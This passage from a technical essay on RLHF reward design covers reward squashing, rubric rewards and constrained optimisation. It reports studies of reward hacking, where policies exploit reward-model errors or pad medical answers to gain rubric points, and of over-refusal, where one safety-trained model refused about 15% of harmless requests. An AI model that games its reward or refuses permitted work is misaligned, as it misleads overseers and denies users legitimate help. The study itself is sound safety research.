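
(1/M) × [ σ(r − r₁) + … + σ(r − r_M) ].

Each term is the Bradley-Terry probability that the new answer would beat a reference answer, which gives the method its name. The policy starts as a copy of the base model, so the differences in reward between new and reference answers start near zero, where the logistic function is steepest. The method uses ten reference answers by default, but one worked about as well.

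Fu and colleagues also prove that if every per-token reward lies between −1 and 1, the variance of the returns is at most 1/(1 − γ)². With their discount factor of γ = 0.999, this bound is one million, so it explains little. A simpler and more useful fact is that a final reward between 0 and 1 has a variance of at most 1/4.

The main comparison used Gemma2-2B, a model with about 2 billion parameters, trained with PPO on about 33,000 examples from UltraFeedback, a public preference data set. The reward model ranked about 70% of test pairs correctly. Each policy trained for one pass through the data. Another language model, DeepSeek-V3, then compared the policy's answers with the base model's on the AlpacaEval benchmark and graded answers to MT-Bench, a set of conversations, from 0 to 10.

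| Reward used in training | Win rate against base model, adjusted for length | MT-Bench grade |
|---|---|---|
| None (the base model itself) | 50.0% | 4.56 |
| Raw score | 0.1% | 1.93 |
| Clipped to one standard deviation around the running mean | 0.0% | 1.26 |
| Standardised by running mean and deviation | 0.03% | 1.51 |
| Rescaled to run from 0 to 1 | 67.0% | 4.88 |
| Logarithm of the logistic function, centred | 47.6% | 4.82 |
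| PAR | 70.8% | 5.06 |
| WARM: average of five reward models' weights | 60.7% | 4.73 |
| ODIN: separate outputs for length and quality, only quality used | 0.0% | 1.36 |
| Regularised reward model | 0.0% | 1.45 |

PAR came first, and rescaling the score from 0 to 1 came second. The policy trained with rescaled scores beat the base model two times in three, while the one trained with standardised scores almost never did. Yet rescaling and standardising are both linear changes to the score, so at any moment they differ, apart from a constant, only in how heavily the KL penalty weighs against it. The penalty's weight in these runs was only 0.005, and Fu and colleagues found that raising it from 0.01 to 0.1 improved the win rate without any squashing. Part of PAR's lead over the raw score may therefore come from a stronger effective penalty, but the benchmark did not test the raw score with a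 heavier penalty.

The failure of clipping has a different explanation. The clipping method in the table sets its ceiling relative to the running mean, so a policy that raises its average score also raises the ceiling. In a separate test, a fixed ceiling of 5 did reduce the damage.

In a second set of experiments, on about 43,000 examples of helpful dialogue, PPO training on the raw score collapsed for Gemma2-9B and Llama3.1-8B, while training with PAR stayed stable. Qwen3-4B-Base did not collapse with either reward. PAR made less difference under GRPO, an algorithm that has no critic, and on Qwen3-4B-Base the raw score finished slightly ahead, with a win rate of about 84% compared with 81% for PAR. On Llama3.1-8B under GRPO, PAR's win rate still fell to about 62% as its score rose, while DPO reached about 74%. A language model again judged the comparisons. Two of the researchers rated 200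 pairs themselves and agreed with the model about 75% of the time, close to their 78% agreement with each other.

According to Fu and colleagues, PAR's main advantage is that training can be stopped over a longer period and still give a good policy, while the best policy reached improves little. An example shows why squashing the reward delays reward hacking but doesn't prevent it. A prompt has three equally likely answers that score 0, 2 and 8, and the 8 is a scoring error. The reference answer scores 0.

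| Answer | Score | Raw score, β = 1 | Squashed score | Squashed, β = 1 | Squashed, β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0 | 0.03% | 0.50 | 24% | 0.5% |
| Second | 2 | 0.2% | 0.88 | 36% | 23% |
| Third (wrongly scored) | 8 | 99.7% | 1.00 | 40% | 76% |

With the raw score, the optimal policy gives the third answer almost all the probability. Squashing cuts that to 40%, but the wrongly scored answer is still the most likely one, and at β = 0.1 its probability rises to 76%. In general, a reward between 0 and 1 can change the odds between two answers by at most a factor of exp(1/β), which is 2.7 at β = 1 and about 22,000 at β = 0.1. At the 0.005 used in the main experiments, the factor is e²⁰⁰, which is practically no restriction, and the optimal policy would give the third answer more than 99.99%. Squashing can limit the damage from a scoring error, but it doesn't rule out any answer.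 It also weakens the preference for the better answer when the scores are right. With only the first two answers available and β = 1, the better one gets 88% on the raw score and 59% on the squashed one.

Squashing reduces high scores without regard to how uncertain each one is. *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF* (Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2026) derives a correction for uncertain scores. If a score's uncertainty follows a bell curve with mean μ and variance s², the corrected reward is μ − s²/(2β). Suppose several reward models disagree about the third answer, with a mean of 8 and a variance of 16, and agree about the other two. At β = 1, the third answer's reward falls to 0 and its probability to 11%. If the models all make the same error, their scores agree and the correction subtracts nothing.

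### Length penalties

Learned rewards often favour long answers, so many developers subtract a fixed amount per token. With a penalty of 0.01 per token, an answer that is 300 tokens longer than another needs a learned reward more than 3 points higher to get the higher total. Developers intend this penalty to change the optimal policy, and it does so for every prompt, including those that need a long answer.

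Excessive length may also be a symptom of another problem. ODIN is meant to remove length from the reward, yet in the comparison above its answers were about four times as long as the base model's and nearly always lost. In *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026), a study of medical answers, training made answers four times as long and less appropriate. Shortening them by 42% did not change how appropriate they were.

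### Fixed penalties for broken rules

Developers can also attach a charge to breaking a particular rule. Mu, Helyar and colleagues (2024), in *Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety*, describe how OpenAI did this for refusals. They broke the desired behaviour into simple statements about an answer, such as "contains a short apology" or "judges the user". A language model estimates the probability φᵢ that each one is true, and the total reward is

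reward model's score + w₁φ₁ + w₂φ₂ + … + w_Nφ_N.

The reward model here had learned only from judgements of helpfulness. To set the weights, the researchers generated four answers to each of about 6,700 prompts, ranging from an ideal one to one with disallowed content. They fitted the weights with a hinge loss, max(0, 1 + total of the worse answer − total of the better one), which is zero once the better answer leads by at least 1. The fit minimises the average loss over these examples, so it does not ensure that every violation the policy might later produce ranks below every acceptable answer.

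Human raters found no disallowed content in 97.3% of the rule-based model's answers, compared with 93.6% for a model trained on helpfulness alone. A model trained on human safety comparisons reached 100%, but it refused about 15% of harmless requests, while the rule-based model refused 3%. The fixed reward weights gave the better balance for overall usefulness, but some violations remained.

Mu and colleagues also tried weights set by hand, with +1 for an ideal answer and −1 for disallowed content. With these weights, an answer with disallowed content still gets the higher total reward if the reward model scores it more than 2 points above the ideal answer. Multiplying the weights by ten raises that threshold to 20 points. The model trained with the larger weights was about as safe as the one trained on human safety comparisons, though hand-set weights generally led to more needless refusals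 than fitted ones.

Later work turns the whole reward into a checklist, or rubric. In *Rubrics as Rewards*, by Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), a language model checks each item and adds up the weights of those an answer satisfies. An essential item is worth 1.0, an important one 0.7, an optional one 0.3 and avoiding a "pitfall" 0.9. For example, a rubric might have one item of each kind, where the pitfall is recommending aspirin for a feverish child. An answer that makes this dangerous recommendation but satisfies every other item earns 2.0 of 2.9 points. An answer that avoids aspirin and includes the essential item, but leaves out the other two, earns only 1.9. Gunjal and colleagues found that such fixed sums "can be brittle", and got better results by letting the judging model give one overall grade with the rubric in view.

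*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* reports the effect of training on such a sum. A 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model improved from 26.6 to 32.1 on the rubric it was trained on, but fell from 54.1 to 26.0 on separate criteria written by physicians. The researchers had also edited the untrained model's answers to 300 medical questions to see which changes affected the reward. Naming a specific item without analysing it added 7.3 points, while deleting the key recommendation removed only 0.9, no more than a neutral paraphrase did. The paper concludes that a policy can miss the crucial decision and still make up the lost points.

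Many rubrics contain few prohibitions. *Eat Your Precision* (Ryu, Kim and colleagues, 2026) cites a count of one widely used collection in which 90.2% of the items require something to be present and 8.6% require something to be absent. The paper uses a harmonic mean to combine coverage with precision, the share of the answer that is both necessary and correct. An answer with coverage of 0.9 and precision of 0.1 then scores 0.18, where an ordinary average would give 0.5. Giving up a smaller amount of precision for coverage can still raise the score, since an answer with coverage of 0.9 and precision of 0.4 scores 0.55, while one with 0.5 on both scores 0.5.

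Changing the weights does not remove this trade-off. *MetaRubric* (2026) raises the weights of groups of criteria that the policy fails more often than average, so the penalty follows the policy's mistakes but does not target a set limit. Safe RLHF, which adjusts its weight to meet such a limit, compared that approach with fixed weights. The written weights may also differ from the effective ones. *How Reward Gain Imbalance Shapes Ranking* (2026) points out that a judge's scores can differ more between good and bad responses on one criterion than on another, so equal weights produce unequal rewards.

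Several newer methods restrict which items can offset each other. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* groups criteria and counts a group only if all its criteria hold, which raised the physicians' measure from 26.0 to 36.8, still well below the untrained model. One group can still offset another, as can the dimensions of an agent's behaviour in *RUBAS* (2026), where breaking a strict rule brings a penalty score on one dimension. *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (2026) sets the entire reward to zero if an essential item fails. *V-Rubrics* (2026) likewise cancels the credit for the rest of the answer if a pitfall is confirmed.

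With a veto of this kind, nothing else in the same answer can make up for a violation, but high rewards on other answers can, because training maximises the average reward. Suppose cautious answers always comply and earn 0.7, while direct answers earn 0.9 when they comply and 0 when they break a rule. If direct answers break a rule 10% of the time, in ways the policy cannot predict, they average 0.81, so the policy that maximises reward gives direct answers. An extra penalty above 1.1 per violation would reverse the choice. If direct answers broke the rule only 1% of the time, the penalty would have to exceed 19.1. Under a fixed penalty, the optimal policy therefore still risks violations wherever the reward gained on compliant answers outweighs the expected penalty.

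## What a constraint requires that a reward does not

A constraint requires training to produce a policy that keeps harm within a limit the developer chooses, however much reward the policy gives up to do so. With a fixed penalty, the developer instead chooses how much reward the policy loses for breaking a rule, and training determines how often the policy breaks it.

The standard framework is the constrained Markov decision process, and the standard reference is Altman's 1999 book of that name. The framework adds one or more costs to the states, actions and rewards of ordinary reinforcement learning, each with its own limit. With one cost and a limit d, the problem is to

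maximise: expected total reward, subject to: expected total cost ≤ d.

A constraint sets a limit, and a policy that meets the limit is feasible. Reward is used only to choose among feasible policies, so an infeasible policy ranks below all of them however much reward it earns. If no policy is feasible, the developer has to loosen the limit or change the system. Reward maximisation doesn't reveal this problem, because some policy always scores highest, even when none is acceptable.

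Chen, As and Krause (2025), in *Learning Safety Constraints for Large Language Models*, apply the framework to text written token by token, allowing each kind of harm its own cost and budget. If the model writes a single answer y to a prompt x, and the answer as a whole has a cost c(x, y), the problem becomes

maximise: average of r(x, y) − β × KL(π ‖ π₀), subject to: average of c(x, y) ≤ d.

In the examples below, a positive cost means that an answer does harm, and a negative cost means that it is safely within the rules.

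### Four strengths of limit

Suppose 99% of a policy's answers have a cost of −1 and 1% have a cost of +50. The average cost is 0.99 × (−1) + 0.01 × 50 = −0.49. The policy does serious harm in 1% of its answers but still meets an average limit of 0, because the safe answers offset the harmful ones.

A developer can choose among at least four kinds of limit:

- The average cost is at most d.
- The probability of a positive cost is at most δ.
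- The average cost of the worst answers, such as the worst 5%, is at most d. Statisticians call this average the conditional value at risk.
- No answer the policy could give has a positive cost.

The table compares the policy above with one that often does slight harm and one that never does any.

| Costs of the policy's answers | Average cost | Probability of harm | Average of the worst 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
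| −1 in 99%, +50 in 1% | −0.49 | 1% | 9.2 |
| −1 in 60%, +1 in 40% | −0.2 | 40% | 1 |
| −1 always | −1 | 0% | −1 |

The first policy looks better than the second by average cost and by probability of harm, but much worse by its worst 5% of answers. A limit on probability ignores severity, since the rare harm would still have a probability of 1% if its cost were 5,000. A limit on the average cost of the worst answers accounts for severity, but it depends on how many answers count as the worst. For the first policy, that average is 50 for the worst 1% and only 0.02 for the worst half.

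A limit on the probability of a harmful answer is also a limit on the average of a simpler cost, which is 1 for a harmful answer and 0 for any other. Results about limits on average cost therefore apply to limits on probability too.

In *Safe RLHF Beyond Expectation*, Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues (2026) compared two ways of limiting cost. Safe RLHF limits the average cost of a policy's answers. Their own method ranks the answers by cost and compares them with the base model's, rank by rank, and it can give all the weight to the worst ranks. They trained Qwen2.5-3B, a 3-billion-parameter model, both ways. The version that concentrated on the worst answers had a higher average cost than the Safe RLHF version but a lower cost among its worst answers. About 97% of its answers counted as safe, compared with 93% for Safe RLHF and 55% for the base model, but it earned lower helpfulness rewards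 than Safe RLHF. Each method had only three training runs, so the sizes of these differences are uncertain, but the two kinds of limit did favour different policies.

### What a guarantee has to state

A complete guarantee might read, "With 95% confidence, the policy's average true cost on prompts drawn from this source is at most 0." Changing any part of this statement changes the guarantee.

The source of the prompts matters because an average limit lets safe behaviour on some prompts offset harm on others. *Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis* (Szepesvári, 2020) gives an example with two states, which can be read as two kinds of prompt. On easy prompts, every answer has a cost of −1. On hard prompts, a bold answer has a reward of 1 and a cost of 1, while a cautious answer has a reward and cost of 0. The average cost may be at most 0. If 60% of prompts are hard, the best policy answers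 two thirds of them boldly. If 90% are hard, it can answer only one in nine boldly. A policy trained on the first mix would have an average cost of 0.5 on the second, even though its behaviour on each prompt had not changed.

An attacker can choose the prompts. Suppose a policy always gives a harmful answer to one prompt in 100,000 and never to the others. In ordinary use, 0.001% of its answers are harmful, but an attacker who finds that prompt succeeds on every attempt. To protect against attackers, a guarantee has to bound the rate of harm on the worst prompt in a stated set.

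The confidence level is needed because any test is finite. If a tester draws 100 answers from the policy that does harm once in a hundred, there is a 37% chance that none is harmful, in which case the measured average cost is −1. To be 95% confident that the probability of harm is below 1%, a tester needs 299 independent answers with no harmful ones. For a probability below one in a million, the tester needs about three million. Chittepu and colleagues cite HC-RLHF, a variant of Safe RLHF that adds a confidence level to the limit on average cost.

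Finally, the cost is usually an estimate. Comparisons between answers do not determine the zero point of the cost scale, which matters for a limit but not for a reward. Chittepu and colleagues found that the base model's average cost was about 0 and set Safe RLHF's limit at −10, so the limit required an improvement over the base model, measured in the cost model's own units. Labels that mark individual answers as safe or unsafe can set a threshold, and Chen and colleagues learn their constraints from such labels. Their learned boundary had a test accuracy of 84% to 91% on three language models, so it would also misjudge some answers.

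If the cost model underestimates the true cost by 0.5 on average, a policy whose average learned cost is exactly at the limit of 0 has a true average cost of 0.5. To apply to the true cost, a proof about the learned cost therefore needs a bound on this error that holds for the trained policy's answers.

The safety percentages in the experiment above have the same weakness, because the cost model that set the limit in training also scored the results. Chittepu and colleagues also tested the models on HarmBench, a set of prompts written to provoke harmful answers, with another language model as the judge. The judge rated the version trained on its worst answers less harmful than Safe RLHF on 29% of prompts, more harmful on 25%, and tied on the rest. Both figures varied by about seven points between training runs, so the difference could easily be chance.

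### A price and a limit

Even a well-chosen penalty cannot always replace a limit. Suppose a risky action has a reward of 1 and a cost of 1, a safe action has a reward and a cost of 0, and the average cost may be at most 0.3. If the policy takes the risky action with probability p, its average reward and average cost are both p, so the best feasible policy takes the risky action 30% of the time.

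If we replace the limit with a fixed penalty λ for each unit of cost, the average total is p × (1 − λ). The best policy always takes the risk if λ is below 1 and never takes it if λ is above 1. If λ is exactly 1, every policy has a total of zero, so taking the risk 30% of the time is optimal, but no better than taking it every time.

Szepesvári uses the term "scalarization fallacy" for the belief that the right penalty multiplier solves a constrained problem. He compares it to rock, paper, scissors. If Bob picks each option a third of the time, Alice does equally well whatever she plays, so she has no reason to mix her choices. But if she always plays rock, Bob can switch to paper and win. Similarly, a multiplier of 1 keeps the policy at 30% only if somebody raises the multiplier when the policy takes more risk, as some algorithms do during training.

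The example reflects a general difference. A problem with a single reward always has an optimal policy that never randomises, but a constrained problem may not. Szepesvári cites a result from Altman's book that the optimal policy needs to randomise in at most as many states as there are constraints. He acknowledges that random decisions are hard to defend where people expect accountability, as with self-driving cars. But excluding them makes the problem much harder, because even checking whether any policy without randomness meets the limits is NP-hard, so no known method does it efficiently in every case.

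The objection to prices loses much of its force for language models. They choose their answers at random anyway, and the KL penalty favours a mixture close to the base model's. Suppose β is 0.1 and the base model takes each action half the time. By the formula for the optimal policy, the odds of the risky action are

p / (1 − p) = exp( (1 − λ) / 0.1 ).

For p to be 30%, the odds must be 3/7, which gives λ = 1 + 0.1 × ln(7/3), or about 1.085. At this value of λ, p = 30% is the only optimum.

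This holds beyond the example. For each prompt, raising the penalty weight reduces the optimal policy's average cost at a rate equal to the variance of the cost divided by β, so the average falls smoothly, without the sudden jump from 100% to 0%. If the set of possible answers is finite, a large enough penalty weight meets any given limit above the lowest average cost the base model's possible answers allow.

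However, the price is right only for the conditions under which the developer calculated it.

| Change | Share of risky actions at a price of 1.085 | Price that would give 30% |
|---|---|---|
| None | 30% | 1.085 |
| Reward of the risky action rises to 1.2 | 76% | 1.285 |
| Reward of the risky action falls to 0.8 | 5% | 0.885 |
| Base probability of the risky action rises to 80% | 63% | 1.223 |
| β rises to 0.2 | 40% | 1.169 |

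Small reward errors matter because the formula divides them by β. When β is 0.1, overstating the risky action's reward by 0.1 multiplies its odds by 2.7. Developers routinely retrain reward models, rescale scores and start from new base models, and each change can make an old penalty too small or too large. The limit of 0.3 would still mean the same thing, although training would have to find a new policy that meets it.

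### What a single reward can express

These calculations bear on the computer scientist Richard Sutton's reward hypothesis, which holds that everything we mean by goals and purposes can be understood as maximising the expected sum of a single reward. Whether constraints are a counterexample depends on what it takes for a reward to express a goal.

If the goal is to follow a particular policy that never randomises and depends only on the current state, a suitable reward always exists. *Utility Theory for Sequential Decision Making* (2022) gives a reward of +1 for the action that the policy would choose and −1 for any other. But a developer would need to know the right policy before writing this reward.

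In *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards*, Skalse and Abate (2024) count a reward as expressing a task only if it ranks all policies in the same order as the task does. They argue that training in complex environments rarely finds the best policy, so the ranking of the others matters too. They prove that a single reward can express a task with several objectives only if the task amounts to a weighted sum of those objectives. A single reward therefore cannot express the task of maximising one objective while keeping another above a threshold, except in special cases, such as when every policy meets the threshold.

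The two-action example shows why. Under any single reward, the average total changes at a constant rate as p rises from 0 to 1, so the reward ranks policies in order of increasing risk, in order of decreasing risk, or all equal. Under the constraint, policies improve up to p = 0.3, and every policy beyond that is worse. No single reward can produce this ranking, because a total that changes at a constant rate cannot peak between 0 and 1.

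Skalse and Abate's theorem does not cover objectives with a KL penalty, which can peak at an intermediate level of risk. If the reward deducts 1.085 for taking the risk, the KL-penalised objective is highest for a policy that takes it 30% of the time, which is also the best policy under the constraint. But the objective ranks the other policies differently. A policy scores below the maximum by β times its KL divergence from the optimal policy, which is about 0.0006 for a policy that takes the risk 35% of the time and 0.012 for one that takes it 10% of the time. The objective therefore ranks the first policy above the second, even though only the second is within the limit. If training ends slightly away from the optimum, the score gives little indication of whether the policy is within the limit.

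Risk aversion raises a similar problem. Someone might prefer a certain return of 5 to an even chance of 11 or nothing, although the gamble has the higher average. Skalse and Abate prove that, with a discount factor of at least 0.5, no second reward can make the return reflect this risk aversion for every conceivable sequence of states and actions. They note an exception for environments that branch like a tree and give no further reward once a branch has ended. A language model writing a single answer works in such an environment, so a developer can apply any transformation to the final score, including those used by the squashing methods. The theorem matters more for agents that can reach the same state by different routes.

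Some requirements concern what could happen, such as "you should always be *able* to return to the start state". Skalse and Abate show that a reward can express such a rule in any one known environment, but no single reward can express it in every environment unless the rule is vacuous. For each environment, a developer would have to make a new list of the states from which return is possible.

Shakerinava, Ravanbakhsh and Oberman (2025), in *Beyond Scalar Rewards*, study the strictest limits. They assume that one outcome is so bad that any chance of it is worse than any gamble without it. They prove that no single number can represent such preferences, but two can: the probability of safety and the expected reward if nothing unsafe happens. The ordering is lexicographic, meaning that expected reward matters only when two policies are equally safe, just as a word's second letter matters in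 a dictionary only when the first letters are the same.

Lexicographic problems are easier to work with than average limits in one respect, because under a mild condition on discounting they always have an optimal policy that never randomises and is best from every starting state. But the ordering puts even a tiny reduction in risk ahead of any gain in usefulness, so a useless assistant that does harm 0.9 times in a million answers ranks above a useful one that does harm once in a million. Shakerinava and colleagues accept that objectives that cannot be traded off at all may be uncommon. They also say that a single reward may be enough when the environment is known and fixed. For example, if any two policies that differ in risk differ by at least 0.001, and no two differ in reward by more than 10, a penalty of more than 10,000 for the unsafe outcome always puts the safer policy first. Setting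 that penalty requires knowing both the smallest difference in risk and the largest difference in reward.

### The defence of the reward hypothesis

In *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2022) conclude that the hypothesis is true of goals that satisfy five axioms and false of all others. The first four come from expected utility theory. Completeness requires that, of any two options, either one is better or both are equally good. Transitivity rules out cycles of preference. Independence requires that if one option is better than another, it stays better when both are mixed in the same proportion with a third. Continuity requires that, for any three options in order of preference, some mixture of the best and the worst is exactly as good as the middle one. The fifth axiom, which Bowling and colleagues add, concerns the effect of delay and makes it possible to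 calculate the reward from each step alone.

Constrained goals can violate both independence and continuity. Bowling and colleagues show this with their own example, but the two-action problem also shows it. Taking the risky action with certainty exceeds the cost limit of 0.3, so the safe action is better. But suppose the agent's choice takes effect only 30% of the time and the safe action happens otherwise. Choosing the risky action then gives an average cost of exactly 0.3 and a higher reward, so it becomes the better choice, which violates independence.

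Continuity requires some mixture of the best and worst options to be exactly as good as the middle one. Here the best option carries a 30% risk, the middle one no risk, and the worst a 100% risk. Mixing even a little of the worst option into the best pushes the average cost above the limit of 0.3, which makes the mixture worse than no risk. The best option on its own is better than no risk, so no mixture is exactly as good.

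On this view, a constrained objective is not a counterexample to the reward hypothesis because it is not a coherent goal. The mathematics is sound, but the dispute then becomes whether to accept the axioms. *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (2024) points out that accepting the hypothesis means ruling out goals that people cannot compare or measure on a common scale, and recommends openness to other ways of describing goals.

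The independence axiom is most convincing for a single decision. If a 30% chance of some harm is worth accepting for a benefit, it is hard to see why a 31% chance would not be. A limit makes more sense when harms add up. Szepesvári gives the example of a government that wants to contain a virus while keeping the economy productive. The damage might rise sharply once hospitals are full, in which case the relevant outcome is the total number of infections. A penalty could express this goal without breaking the axioms, but it would have to rise steeply with the total rather than by a fixed amount per infection.

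A developer might also set a limit while accepting every axiom. People may be able to say that one harmful answer in a million is tolerable, but not how many points a reward model should deduct for that answer. The right penalty may exist, but they would have to find it by checking which penalty keeps harm within the limit.

In practice, the two sides disagree less than their conclusions suggest. Szepesvári considers the reward hypothesis limiting for problems with constraints, but he still recommends improving methods for a single reward, because an algorithm can reuse them while it adjusts the penalty for violating the constraint. *Reward is enough for convex MDPs* (Zahavy, O'Donoghue and colleagues, 2021) reaches a similar position for a broad class of problems that includes constrained ones. It shows that no fixed reward can express these problems in general, but that an algorithm can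 solve them as a game in which one player improves the policy and the other keeps changing the reward.

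## Why the standard objective rules nothing out

Even a perfect version of RLHF would not forbid anything. Suppose the reward model predicts people's choices exactly, and training finds the policy that maximises the average score minus the KL penalty. That policy can still give answers that nobody would accept. Real reward models make errors and real training stops short of the optimum, which causes further problems.

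### Scores without a zero

Suppose a labeller compares two good birthday poems, then two dangerous answers about a child's dose of a medicine, and picks the slightly better one each time. Both choices are recorded in the same form, as a winner and a loser. If labellers prefer the two winners equally often, a perfect reward model gives the two pairs the same difference in score. Its scores don't show that both medicine answers should always be kept from users.

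More comparisons of the same kind would not help. Rafailov and colleagues proved that adding the same amount to every score for a prompt changes neither the predicted choices nor the optimal policy.

Suppose the base model gives only three answers to a prompt, all equally likely, and the reward model scores them 5, 4 and 3. With β at 1, the optimal policy gives them 67%, 24% and 9% of the time. If the developer decides that all three are unacceptable and lowers their scores to −5, −6 and −7, these percentages don't change. A reward model is therefore "not an absolute measurement device", in the words of the textbook *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026).

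Under Skalse and colleagues' general test, data are sufficient for a purpose if every reward function that fits the data leads to the same result. Comparisons are therefore sufficient for finding the optimal policy of the standard objective, but not for deciding whether an answer is acceptable. For any given threshold, one perfectly fitting reward function can score the answer above it and another can score it below.

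Labellers can compare a dangerous answer with a refusal. If they prefer the refusal, it gets the higher score, and training makes it more likely. But the refusal's score doesn't separate allowed answers from forbidden ones. Labellers also rank refusals below ordinary helpful answers, and perhaps below some answers that break a minor rule, while an answer that scores lower than a refusal may be forbidden or just useless.

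A single overall preference also mixes safety with everything else that labellers care about. *Preferred, Not Safer* (2026) examined 5,168 comparisons in which clinicians chose between two medical answers and also rated them on separate safety criteria. Depending on the criterion, the clinicians rated the answer they chose no higher than the rejected one in 39.0% to 46.0% of cases. In 19.8% of cases, the chosen answer had no advantage on any of the available safety criteria. These figures include ties, and a tie can mean that both answers were safe or that both were dangerous. A reward model that predicted every choice correctly would still not distinguish safe ties from dangerous ones.

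Developers can collect the missing information separately. *PKU-SafeRLHF* (Ji, Hong and colleagues, 2024) contains safety labels for 265,000 question-answer pairs, covering 19 categories of harm and three levels of severity, in addition to 166,800 preference records. Annotators for *BeaverTails* (2023), a related data set, had to rank unsafe answers below safe ones, so they had to judge whether each answer was safe as well as which one was safer.

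*Enhancing Safety in Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback via Rectified Policy Optimization* (Peng, Guo and colleagues, 2024) explains how safety labels fix the zero point of the cost scale. It treats the label "unsafe" as a judgment that the answer is more harmful than an imaginary answer with a cost of 0. By the Bradley-Terry formula, the probability that a labeller calls an answer with cost c unsafe is then σ(c), which is 12% for a cost of −2. Adding 5 to every cost would leave all the comparisons between answers unchanged, but it would raise this probability to 95%, which would no longer match the safety labels.

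The loss in *Enhancing LLM Safety via Constrained Direct Preference Optimization* (2024) has one term for comparisons and one for safety labels. The comparison term uses the difference between two answers' costs, as in ordinary reward modelling. The label term is −log σ(s × c), where c is the answer's cost and s is 1 for an unsafe answer and −1 for a safe one. Training therefore pushes the costs of unsafe answers above 0 and those of safe answers below 0.

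*Certifiable Safe RLHF* (Pandit, Ganguly and colleagues, 2025) objects that the comparisons can outweigh the labels. Five answers to a prompt have five labels but ten possible comparisons, and 20 answers have 20 labels but 190. A safe answer judged less safe than many others may end up with a positive cost. The paper calls this a structural flaw. But if the labels and comparisons are consistent and costs can take any value, a model can satisfy both by giving all safe answers strongly negative costs and keeping the gaps between them. The conflict arises when the network or its training limits the costs, so it doesn't affect the ideal case considered here.

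Absolute labels therefore supply the missing zero, which comparisons alone can't provide. But the standard objective doesn't use the zero, because adding the same constant to every score for a prompt doesn't change the policy. The developer also needs a limit on the cost, or a penalty that starts where the cost becomes positive.

### What an average allows

The standard objective averages the score over all prompts and all the answers a policy might give, so better poems seem able to offset worse medical advice.

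In the ideal case, a policy can set its probabilities for each prompt independently. The exact solution then optimizes each prompt separately, so making medical advice worse would not improve poems. However, a real language model uses the same parameters for every prompt. An update that improves one kind of answer may make another worse, and it still counts as an improvement in training if the average rises.

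Whitfill and Slocum (2025), in *Beyond Ordinal Preferences*, observed such trade-offs when they tracked the loss on 100 prompts outside the training set during a DPO training run. The average loss fell, but the loss on 27% of the prompts was higher than at the start. This shows that a model can improve on average while getting worse on many individual prompts. However, this is a single run, and a higher loss means a poorer fit to people's choices, not necessarily more harm.

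Whitfill and Slocum argue that comparisons give no sound basis for such trade-offs. Suppose one version of a model corrects a dangerous medical error, and another improves the style of two harmless answers. People may value the medical correction at 100 and each style improvement at 0.2, but a record of wins and losses contains one win for the first version and two for the second. Whitfill and Slocum prove that no training algorithm that receives only such records can always select the model people would prefer.

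The Bradley-Terry model estimates the size of an improvement from how often people choose it, but people can agree almost unanimously on trivial improvements. Almost everyone prefers an answer without an obvious spelling mistake to the same answer with one, and correct medical advice to dangerous advice. If people choose each improvement 98% of the time, a perfect reward model gives both a gap of about 4. Correcting two spelling mistakes then adds about 8 to the total score, twice as much as correcting the dangerous advice.

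As a remedy, Whitfill and Slocum asked five labellers how much they would pay for one answer instead of another, for more than 25,000 pairs. The labellers said this took roughly 6% to 10% longer than simply choosing. A model trained on the amounts predicted new ones with a squared error 56% lower than a model trained on choices. The test favours the first model, because it was trained to predict payments, but the result suggests that choices omit some information about how strong people's preferences are.

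Payments still don't set a limit. They measure the difference in value between two answers, so they don't fix a zero point either. The training that Whitfill and Slocum propose also maximises an average. With the values above, 501 improvements in style would outweigh correcting the medical error. Whitfill and Slocum's proof that this method finds the preferred model assumes that preferences satisfy independence and continuity, the two axioms that a limit can violate.

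Even a separate limit on average cost can allow harmful answers, because safe answers can offset them. Peng and colleagues tested a language model that already met such a limit even though nearly half of its answers were unsafe. Further training under the limit did not make it safer. The standard objective lacks even this weak limit, so an unsafe answer matters only through its effect on the average score.

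### Probabilities that never reach zero

A language model computes a number for each possible next token, then turns these numbers into probabilities by taking the exponential of each and dividing by the sum of the exponentials. Exponentials of finite numbers are always positive, so every token has a positive probability, and so does every answer. Most answers have extremely small probabilities, which a computer may round to zero, but the model has no separate way to mark an answer as impossible.

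The standard RLHF objective adds no hard constraint on the model's answers. Its closed-form solution multiplies the base model's probability of each answer by exp(score/β), then normalizes. This factor is positive for any finite score, so every answer that the base model can produce remains possible.

Suppose that forbidden answers together have a base probability p, and that they all score Δ points below all the others. Their share under the optimal policy is

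p × exp(−Δ/β) / ( 1 − p + p × exp(−Δ/β) ).

The table gives this share for p = 1% and β = 1. It also shows how often people would choose a forbidden answer over an acceptable one, according to the Bradley-Terry model.

| Gap in score | People choose the forbidden answer | Forbidden answers per million |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 12% of the time | 1,365 |
| 5 | 0.67% | 68 |
| 10 | 0.0045% | 0.46 |
| 15 | 0.00003% | 0.003 |

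With a gap of 5, about 68 answers in a million are forbidden, and with a gap of 10, about one in two million. The rate falls quickly as the gap grows, but it depends on how strongly people prefer the acceptable answers, on β and on the base model. The objective includes no maximum rate.

The objective also changes little when the rate of forbidden answers is wrong. At a gap of 5, a policy that never gave a forbidden answer would total only 0.000068 points less than the optimum, because the penalty for moving away from the base model would rise slightly more than the average score. A policy with ten times the optimal rate, or about 680 forbidden answers per million, would lose less than 0.001 points, which a tiny improvement in style on all the other answers would make up for.

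A smaller β reduces the rate. With β at 0.1 and a gap of 5, about two answers in 10²⁴ are forbidden, too few to ever observe. But this figure depends on the ideal assumptions. Real training only approximates the optimum, and a smaller β also magnifies every error in the reward model. The formula therefore shows only that no finite score excludes forbidden answers, not how often a real system will give them.

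### Excluding answers outright

A developer could give forbidden answers a score of minus infinity. In the formula for the optimal policy, exp(−∞) is 0, so that policy never gives those answers.

Human comparisons can't establish that a forbidden answer should score infinitely lower than an allowed one. If people never chose a forbidden answer, the Bradley-Terry model would fit best with an infinite gap between the two scores. But a gap of 10 already implies only one such choice in about 22,000 comparisons, so a finite data set with no such choices can't distinguish a large gap from an infinite one. A reward model's output also stays finite, however long it trains.

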